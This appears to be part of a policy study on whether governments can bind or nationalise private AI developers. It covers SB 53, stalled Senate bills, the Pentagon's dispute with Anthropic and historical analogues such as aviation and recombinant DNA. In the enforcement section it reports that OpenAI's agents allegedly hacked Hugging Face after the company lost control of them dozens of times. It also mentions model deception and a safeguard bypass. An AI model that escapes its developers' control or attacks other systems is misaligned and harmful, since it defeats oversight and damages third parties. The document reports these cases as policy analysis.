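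Unlike a pledge, the EU's AI Act binds companies that don't agree to it. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies still had to obey the Act and find other ways to prove that they did.

### Enforcement so far

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, so the watchdog could not sue OpenAI under the law.

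California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but under older laws. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. The suit followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

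SB 53 might have been hard to use here. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it against its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company might meet neither test. But California still had binding authority over a private developer under laws that long predate AI. Bonta has asked for damages and for a court order to stop the risky activities. If he wins, a judge could restrict how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53 does not let the state do.

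Enforcement elsewhere has hardly begun. The Commission could not fine the developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. It is too early to say how much these laws change what companies do.

### The federal rule that lasted fifteen months

The US federal government had a binding rule before any of them. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report to the government on their most powerful models. The Act, a Cold War law, lets the government demand information from industry and makes refusal punishable by fines or prison.

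A company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model weights, and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have required these reports every quarter. It had not finished the regulation when Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the executive order behind the requirements that day.

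Private ownership did not prevent Biden from requiring companies to report test results, which he could do without their consent or a new vote in Congress. The rule was weak, since a company that reported alarming results could still release its model. It was also easy to undo because it rested on an executive order rather than a statute. The Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so on his first day back in office.

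### The Senate in September 2026

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Several would have given the federal government more power over developers than SB 53 gives California.

| Proposal | Main backers | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Warner (Democrat) | give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before it goes on sale; fine companies at least $100,000 a day for failing to comply |
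| Senate Commerce talks | Thune and Cruz (Republicans), Klobuchar (Democrat) | create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner and Schatz (Democrats) | create an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards and 45 days' access before release |
| Frontier Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | require public safety frameworks and override state laws on AI development for three years |
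| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | have the Energy Department test advanced models |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |

The talks led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had the most powerful backers, because Thune leads the Senate's Republican majority and Cruz chairs its Commerce Committee. Their bill would have created a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask them to prove that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the government could also stop the release of certain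 models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests.

The talks had stopped by the end of the month. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the two parties had not reached an agreement and that the committee could take up a bill only after the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

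On 29 September, the day the companies signed their accord with Trump, Senator Mark Warner tried to pass his second bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz objected. The bill would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and given it access to new models at least 45 days before release, 15 days more than the maximum in the White House's voluntary framework. It would also have required developers to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

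Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives Cruz's reasons. He thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and described AI as a race with China. Warner answered that he had pared the bill down as far as he could.

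One senator's objection is weak evidence of how the others would have voted. Senators often ask for unanimous consent when they expect someone to refuse, so that an opponent goes on record. But the bill would have struggled in an ordinary vote too, because most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and the House's Republican leaders and the president opposed regulation.

### Amodei's proposal

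Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for stronger government powers in November 2026. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

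Blocking training would go well beyond SB 53 and most of the Senate's proposals, which deal with models that already exist. It would be like the AEC refusing a construction permit, though the government would need to know what a company was training and why it was dangerous. The evaluators working inside the company, as federal inspectors do at nuclear plants, could help the government learn this.

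Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Trump's adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Industries commonly benefit from their own regulation in this way, because rules that a large company can easily afford may keep out smaller rivals. The risk is real if the law covers small developers. But a waiting period that applied only to the strongest models would mostly delay the leading companies, including Anthropic, and give their rivals time to catch up. A company that wanted protection from competitors could have asked for a rule that delayed its own models less.

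### Causes of delay that come from private ownership

A government program can lobby Congress, but private companies have more freedom to spend money on politics. OpenAI disclosed spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though much of that was for its other businesses.

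Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a group that favors light regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports stronger AI safeguards.

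These sums show that companies think legislation is worth influencing, but they don't show that the companies decided the outcome. The money went to both sides. According to Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026), OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate Commerce talks in September. Barmann notes that by November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive bill that Congress had not passed. The bill would have overridden state laws, so a company might support it partly to escape stricter rules in California or New York.

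Private companies can also claim legal rights against the government. In December 2025 xAI sued over a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that it violated xAI's right to free speech. The American Bazaar reports that a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. In April 2026 xAI also challenged Colorado's AI law on constitutional grounds, according to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*.

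The contractors at Hanford had no comparable rights over plutonium production. Lawsuits like xAI's can slow enforcement and may make legislators more cautious, but California's law took effect on time and remained enforceable while xAI's case was pending.

Trade secrets have had a clearer effect on what the laws say. SB 53 allows companies to black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. The state's records of safety incidents are exempt from public disclosure. These provisions let the state regulate companies without exposing their methods, but they leave outsiders with less evidence to judge whether the law works.

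Governments also depend on companies to know what a good rule would be. SB 53 avoids this problem by letting each developer write its own framework. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Senator Thom Tillis suggests that companies "get a kind of Manhattan Project going" to work out how to regulate themselves, after which Congress could turn some of the results into law. His analogy reverses the relationship in the real Manhattan Project, where the army had control over the companies.

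Others reject this order. In a letter to the Senate's leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies. Consulting developers makes sense because Congress needs their expertise, but Congress doesn't have to wait for them. The AEC depended on General Electric's engineers and still decided which of the company's private reactors could run.

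### Causes that do not

Divisions between and within the parties have little to do with who owns the models. Congress has rarely passed major bipartisan laws on any subject in recent decades, except around crises (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Several AI bills had sponsors from both parties in September, but none had enough support to pass.

Republicans disagreed among themselves too. Josh Hawley wanted to require testing before release, while Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could "self-police". The day after Cruz blocked Warner's bill, he blocked one from a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn, that would have let people sue over deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI). Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) describes a long-running rift between Cruz and Blackburn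 over how to regulate AI.

Trump's opposition was another obstacle. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had great power over the companies. He could have vetoed even a bill that won 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

The dispute over state AI laws has held up federal bills since 2025. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. California Attorney General Rob Bonta says he had written to congressional leaders several times to oppose the ban. President Trump then issued an executive order to discourage states from regulating AI, and Senator Brian Schatz announced a bill to repeal the order.

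Cruz would not accept a federal standard that left the state laws in place. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposed overriding them if the federal standard was too weak. A strong standard that overrode the state laws could satisfy both, but each side has a reason to refuse what the other usually offers.

Private ownership helps explain why this dispute arose. Companies that sell models in every state want one set of rules, whereas a federal laboratory would be largely immune from state regulation. But the dispute is also about how much power states should have, which Americans argue about in areas from health care to elections. Party politics and federalism explain better than private ownership why Congress has not settled it.

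Rivalry with China is even harder to attribute to ownership. Johnson warned that a moratorium on AI development would cause the United States to lose its lead. A government-owned AI program would face the same argument, and perhaps a stronger one if the military ran it. The AEC's plants faced similar pressure to produce more during the race with the Soviet Union.

### What Sacramento and Brussels add

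California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act impose binding rules on private AI developers, so private ownership does not rule out binding law. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the same owners in every jurisdiction, so ownership alone cannot explain why Congress has passed no comparable law.

California is a better test than New York because it has more to lose. Several leading developers have their headquarters there, and their lobbyists know the legislature well. The state still passed SB 53 within three years of ChatGPT's release. In both states, Democrats controlled the governor's office and both chambers, and no rule like the U.S. Senate's required 60 percent of members to agree. This suggests that party control and voting rules explain much of the difference between these states and Congress, although the federal government also has to worry about China in a way that a state does not.

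Europe has the strongest of the three laws. It also has few frontier developers of its own, so a strict law puts fewer local jobs and investments at risk. California, where the industry is largest, passed a much lighter law after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. With so few cases this could be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that private investment affects how strong a binding law is more than whether a government can pass one.

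## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and proposals for state ownership

California and the European Union passed new laws to regulate AI developers. In early 2026 the US Defense Department tried to use existing laws to make one developer, Anthropic, obey it. The dispute is the best test so far of how much a government can get from an AI company it does not own.

### A contract with two exceptions

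In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the department from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further action by a human operator.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked how the military was using Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict other operations. That month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's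 chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Amodei refused, saying that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense but that current AI was too unreliable to run them.

The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about who decides what a model may do. The answer would have made little practical difference in the short term, because the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon. General Electric made plutonium at Hanford but never had a comparable say in how the government used it.

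### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains the three powers that mattered here:

1. The president can put the government's orders ahead of a company's other orders. Agencies do this regularly, including for software. Anthropic would have had to serve the military first, but with the same product that everyone else gets.
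2. The president can require a company to accept and perform a contract.
3. The president can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks national defense needs. The government rationed copper and aluminum this way during the Korean War but has barely used the power since.

These powers go much further than the part of the Act behind President Biden's 2023 reporting rule.

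Lawyers disagree about whether the president could have used these powers to remove Anthropic's two prohibitions. The government could argue that Claude without the prohibitions is the same product on different terms, and that the power to allocate services covers those terms. Anthropic could answer that it doesn't sell Claude without the prohibitions to anyone, and that the Act does not clearly let the president order a company to supply a new product. Rozenshtein thinks that neither argument is certain to win, but that the Act's broad wording arguably favors the government.

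The government would have had a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restrictions built into the model, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Anthropic could also have argued that such an order violated the First Amendment by making the company express values it rejects, though courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech.

Hegseth never had to test these arguments, because the administration had apparently dropped the threat by 27 February. Forcing Anthropic to supply its product had also been hard to reconcile with his other threat, to declare the company a security risk, which implied that the product was too dangerous to use.

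The Act would have been even less help to a government that wanted to own Anthropic. It originally let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Most of the remaining powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would extend them for five years.

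### The blacklist and the courts

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth wrote on social media that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic (Venable, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026). If enforced literally, this ban could have cut Anthropic off from Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, and perhaps put it out of business.

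The formal measures that followed were narrower. Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

| Measure | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to compel supply, 24 February | Defense Production Act | no order followed |
| Ban on use by all federal agencies, 27 February | presidential directive | a judge in San Francisco blocked enforcement on 26 March |
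| Supply chain designation, 3 March | a military procurement law | the same judge struck it down on 27 August |
| Supply chain designation, 3 March | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | an appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she concluded officials wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising them and had no good reason to think it would sabotage its model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) adds that she pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk.

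The Washington court ruled the opposite way, two to one, because the 2018 law defines a supply chain risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so it stops working when the government needs it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it could not turn Claude off remotely, but the court replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

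This part of the ruling shows a weakness in the government's position as a buyer. Even if the Pentagon held its own copy of Claude, it would still depend on Anthropic for the next version.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean something deceptive, like sabotage, and thought a company openly enforcing its contract did not qualify. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

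Her warning matters for other companies too, because if a limit on how the government may use a product can count as a security risk, a supplier that insists on one may lose all its defense work. In Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argues that if the government did not trust the company, it could simply have stopped buying from it. The government's lawyer answered that the Pentagon had to act quickly. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House quoted in Noahpinion, thought cancelling the contract would have been reasonable. But he saw the threat to Anthropic's other business as an attack on private property, because it showed every investor that the government could ruin a company for refusing its terms.

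On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

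For now, Anthropic cannot get defense contracts, and contractors cannot use Claude for Pentagon work. They can still use it for other customers, and civilian agencies can still buy it, as MeriTalk explained after the courts first split in April. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

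The government could punish Anthropic but could not get Claude on its own terms. It had to find other suppliers, which was possible because OpenAI and xAI were willing to sell. Replacing Claude was slow. In March the department had ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, but on 11 September it was still moving classified work to other companies' models, and expected to finish by October (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have told the company's staff to change the terms, without a court case, a blacklist or a replacement.

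### Proposals to make AI a government project

The best-known forecast of a government takeover came two years before the dispute, in a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He argued that vast increases in spending and computing power would soon produce AI able to do any intellectual job. He thought such AI would decide wars, so the government would not leave it to a start-up in San Francisco. He expected a few hundred top researchers to move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028 to work on what he called "The Project". He said this might be a joint venture between the government, AI developers and cloud companies, so the government would not need to seize the companies outright.

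The period his forecast covers has only just begun, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. Washington has moved somewhat in the direction he predicted, since developers now share unreleased models with government testers. But the companies still own the models, hire the researchers and decide what to train.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for the "Manhattan Project-like program" that Gibbons criticises. The proposal resembled the Manhattan Project less than its name suggests, because companies would run the race to advanced AI with government funding. The commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and to give their supplies the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act.

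Soon after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that it had long seemed to him that building human-level AI might be better as a government project. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*, which quotes him, argues that governments cannot remain only "customers and occasional regulators" of technology that may end up running much of public life.

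Noah Smith argues that a state can no longer make laws or protect its people if it lets someone else acquire more military power than it has, so he thinks any government will try to take control of AI once it becomes a weapon of mass destruction. This explains why states restrict weapons, but it doesn't justify owning the companies that make them. Private companies build America's tanks and fighter jets, and the law controls who may buy them.

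In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for public ownership. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that a few "oligarchs" should not control. He is particularly angry about a bill Anthropic is promoting that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permitting AI to harm up to 50 people at a time.

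That reading is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't legalise smaller harms, and California's SB 53 uses similar numbers to define a catastrophe. Ackerman has a better point about secrecy. AI researchers say their products might kill everyone, and the public cannot see inside the companies to judge whether this is a sincere warning or a way to impress investors. But inspectors could find that out without the government buying the companies, and government ownership does not guarantee openness. The government owned Hanford and hid its radioactive releases from the people living nearby.

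### Control without a full takeover

A government can take some of an owner's powers without buying a whole company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the United States will add controls in stages. Companies would first report on their training runs and computing power. Later they might need permission for certain releases, and then might do part of their work inside classified government programs. It predicts an outright takeover only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

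Security controls already work partly this way. Anthropic disabled two models in June 2026 after the government acted on concerns about a way to bypass the safeguards of one of them, Claude Fable 5. Public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud business, which hosts Anthropic's models, had alerted officials. The government temporarily kept customers from using the model even though it did not own it. The Cairo Review objects that nobody had settled who has the authority to make such a decision, so officials and companies improvised.

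The government could also take shares in the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that it own half of each large AI company. Trump administration officials have held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or a portion of the profits. One precedent is the government's purchase of about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

A stake of this size gives the public some of the profit but little control. The Intel deal, for example, did not include a board seat. Owning shares may even weaken regulation, because the government loses money when it delays a product. The AEC had a similar conflict when it both promoted and licensed private reactors. A half share like the one Sanders wants would give the government real power over management, but also a larger conflict of interest.

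In a joint project, the government would supply money, secure buildings or computing power, while companies supplied models and staff. Control would depend on the contract. The government might own everything the project produced, as it did at Hanford, or it might only get early access to a model that the company later sold.

### What the Genesis Mission owns

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific discovery with AI, resembles such a project. Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

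The department owns the participating national laboratories, their supercomputers and their large scientific datasets. It inherited several of the laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, from the AEC. It does not own the frontier models that companies bring to the project, and the order gives it no power to stop or redirect those companies' other work.

Zhang concludes in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* that America has gone from owner to "mere tenant". Trump's order tells the energy secretary to secure access to proprietary data and to identify resources that industry could provide. It also calls for policies on who will own the resulting inventions, a question the Manhattan Project settled by controlling the patents. The order does not guarantee any money, and Zhang counts six uses of "subject to available appropriations".

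Zhang is right about ownership but exaggerates the decline. The Manhattan Project also relied on companies for skills the government lacked. The Genesis Mission was set up to do science with AI, so its modest powers are weak evidence of what the government could do if it wanted to build a frontier model itself.

### Would government ownership hold back AI?

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects every form of state ownership, including outright ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and government shares or profit-sharing, which he calls "soft" nationalisation. His main argument is that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and competing companies find out by trying many and dropping the failures. If the government owned the companies, officials would have to decide which firms to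 support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses to allow, and politics would influence their choices. Thierer also fears that state ownership would harm free speech and American competitiveness. He thinks broad taxes and general regulations could deal with AI's problems without these harms.

One possible reply, from The Strategist, is that if AI systems can help build their successors, a company with a small lead could pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Competition would then end in monopoly, and the choice would be between a private one and a public one. People who think AI is advancing too fast may also welcome slower innovation.

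Thierer's suggestion of ordinary regulation is harder to answer, because a law that leaves the companies in private hands could provide almost anything that supporters of nationalisation want, such as inspections, limits on training or a share of the profits. A takeover would also need a vote in Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during a war. Senators who could not agree on 45 days of testing are unlikely to agree on buying OpenAI, so nationalisation would probably not get around Congress's failure to pass a regulatory law.

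### Most military technology stays in private hands

Aschenbrenner's critics point out that his reasoning would also have implied a Manhattan Project for electricity. A country without electricity would lose any modern war, yet governments mostly buy it like everyone else. The same goes for steel, computers and jet engines. A state can keep a bomber secret by protecting its design and final production steps, while leaving the rest of the supply chain open. Nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of the production process the government controls.

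Whether AI is more like electricity or the bomb depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into a weapon. If the military has to add secret data, special software and its own equipment, it can protect those additions and buy the model. But if the model is dangerous as soon as training ends, protecting what the military adds afterward is too late.

Anthropic's Mythos gives some support to the second view. The company first offered the model only to selected organisations because it could hack well without any military additions. But Anthropic later sold a public version with safeguards, so even a model with dangerous abilities did not have to be kept inside a government laboratory. The case for state ownership would be much stronger if such safeguards could not be made to work.

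### Power in fewer hands

State ownership could also give too much power to whoever runs the government. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic objected to the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had to argue with it in public and in court. If the government had owned Claude, an official could have privately ordered a change to allow that use.

Supporters of state ownership worry more about executives, whom voters cannot remove. Smith fears that a few executives, each with an extremely powerful AI, could effectively become warlords. The Strategist likewise describes an oligopoly of AI companies as an unacceptable concentration of power.

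Both dangers are real, but elections alone are a weak safeguard against misuse of a secret program. Laws would help more, but by April 2026 Congress had not passed any on how the Defense Department may use AI models. Until it does, state ownership would remove a company's ability to refuse without replacing it with a legal limit. That ability is itself a limited safeguard. After Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" of its AI, the Pentagon bought AI from competitors that agreed to those terms.

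### The price

Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). That is almost eleven times the cost of the Manhattan Project at 2026 prices, and Anthropic is only one of several AI companies. The government would have to pay for any it took over, because the Constitution requires fair compensation for private property. Paying too little would also frighten investors in other industries the government might want to take over.

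The comparison makes a takeover look worse than it is in one respect, because the Manhattan Project produced nothing to sell. An AI company has customers, and its profits could repay some of the purchase price if the government kept selling AI. If the government bought the companies to restrict access to their models, it would lose the revenue that made them worth so much.

### What the government would have to take over

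In 1946 Congress transferred the nuclear program from one part of the government to another. To bring frontier AI under state ownership, the government would have to acquire it from private owners, and some AI developers are hard to separate from the rest of a business. Google DeepMind, for example, is part of a company that also sells advertising and runs a search engine. The data centers that developers use often belong to other companies.

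The AEC also had only one customer, the government. AI companies sell to businesses and individuals around the world. A foreign bank might not want to depend on a model owned by the US government, and its own government might forbid it from doing so. The Cairo Review warns that each increase in Washington's influence over releases makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to foreign buyers. Nationalisation could therefore reduce the share of the world's AI that the United States has any control over.

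The government would also find it difficult to take back knowledge about AI. Congress could classify almost everything about making a bomb because wartime secrecy had kept most of it out of print. AI researchers have published many of their methods, and anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep it. Researchers who know the unpublished methods could join a foreign company if they disliked working for the government, whereas many of the AEC's senior scientists had few other places to continue their work. Some AI researchers already work abroad, including at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London.

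No other country had the bomb in 1946, so the United States could keep its monopoly for a few years through secrecy. Chinese companies, however, already build advanced AI. A US government takeover of American AI companies would not stop them, and might persuade Beijing to tighten state control over them.

Beijing has far more power over private business than Washington does, but it has so far not taken over China's AI companies. According to the Cairo Review, it steers them through licensing, data rules, access to computing power and informal guidance. A takeover might drive away the engineers and slow the work that make the companies useful. If even the Chinese government prefers to direct AI developers without owning them, the American government has still less reason to assume that ownership is the way to control them.

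## Aviation, genetic engineering and encryption as further tests

Aviation, genetic engineering and encryption are further tests of the ownership argument because the US government had no legal monopoly on any of them. If private development delays binding rules, all three should have gone without such rules for a long time. Only aviation did, and in the last years before it was regulated, aviation companies were asking Congress for a law.

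### Why aviation companies wanted a regulator

The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, and for more than twenty years anyone in the United States could carry passengers without a federal licence. TIME's *Aeronautics Dangerous Gypsies* reported the industry's figures for 1922. Established companies flew about half of the country's 1,200 civilian aircraft and had 12 accidents, which injured seven people. "Gypsy" pilots, who bought old military planes cheaply and sold rides wherever they could, had 122 accidents and injured 100. The tenfold difference is hard to dismiss, even though the figures came from a trade association with an interest in blaming the gypsies and don't include the hours each group flew.

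The established companies needed federal rules to build a business. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, lists their problems, including a sceptical public, no liability insurance, and no network of airports and marked routes. A licence would reassure a nervous passenger, and probably an insurer, that someone had checked the plane and the pilot, and it would force barnstormers to repair their planes or stop flying. Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, called aviation the only industry that favoured its own regulation. Lee (1984), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, considers this hyperbole, but describes how Hoover got trade associations to propose solutions that the government then helped carry out.

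Even so, several bills failed in the early 1920s. Manufacturers distrusted each other, defenders of states' rights feared federal power, and many politicians still suspected an "aviation trust" of wasting public money during the First World War.

Two events in 1925 helped to end the deadlock. Congress turned airmail routes over to private contractors, which brought big investors into the industry. Then the Navy airship *Shenandoah* crashed in a storm, and Billy Mitchell, an outspoken Army officer, accused the government of criminal neglect. President Calvin Coolidge worried that Congress would respond with unnecessary and expensive legislation, so he appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow. The board heard 99 witnesses, reported in just over a month and recommended a civil aviation bureau in the Commerce Department. On 20 May 1926, Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act, which applied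 to private planes.

The new regulator, the Aeronautics Branch, issued its first rules on 31 December. According to the FAA profile *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, every aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce needed a licence, as did its pilots and mechanics. Owners, pilots and mechanics eventually had until 1 May 1927 to apply or risk a $500 fine. Applicants could keep working until July while they waited for a decision.

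The government therefore had licensing power over a private industry within eight months of the Act. But the FAA also notes that the Act required the commerce secretary to foster aviation as well as regulate it, a conflict of roles that the AEC later shared. As one sign of this conflict, Randy Johnson (2000) describes in *The "Rock"* how the Branch kept its accident findings secret until the press and politicians put pressure on it from late 1928.

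### Genetic engineering and the power of grants

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer. Participants at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and in 1974 an Academy panel asked scientists to postpone certain experiments. Vermeer (2024) reports in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for RAND, that university and industrial laboratories universally observed the pause. Vermeer cites Paul Berg, one of the scientists who led the effort.

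The panel also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and NIH did so in October 1974. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and recommended letting research continue with precautions matched to each experiment's suspected risk. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and microbes less able to survive outside them. The advisory committee turned these recommendations into guidelines, which NIH issued on 23 June 1976.

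The guidelines were not a law, but the government could enforce them through its grants, because a university that ignored them risked losing its funding. NIH (1976) announced that they applied immediately to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies then agreed to require the same of the researchers they funded. The government could therefore set safety rules for laboratories it did not own, as long as they needed its money.

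Companies that paid for their own research were outside this system. The government's *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* states that no statute allowed the government to make them follow the guidelines. It offered faster processing of patent applications to companies that certified that they followed the guidelines "either in whole or in part", so a company could get the benefit while ignoring some of the rules. Judith Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982) nevertheless found that most companies had decided to comply.

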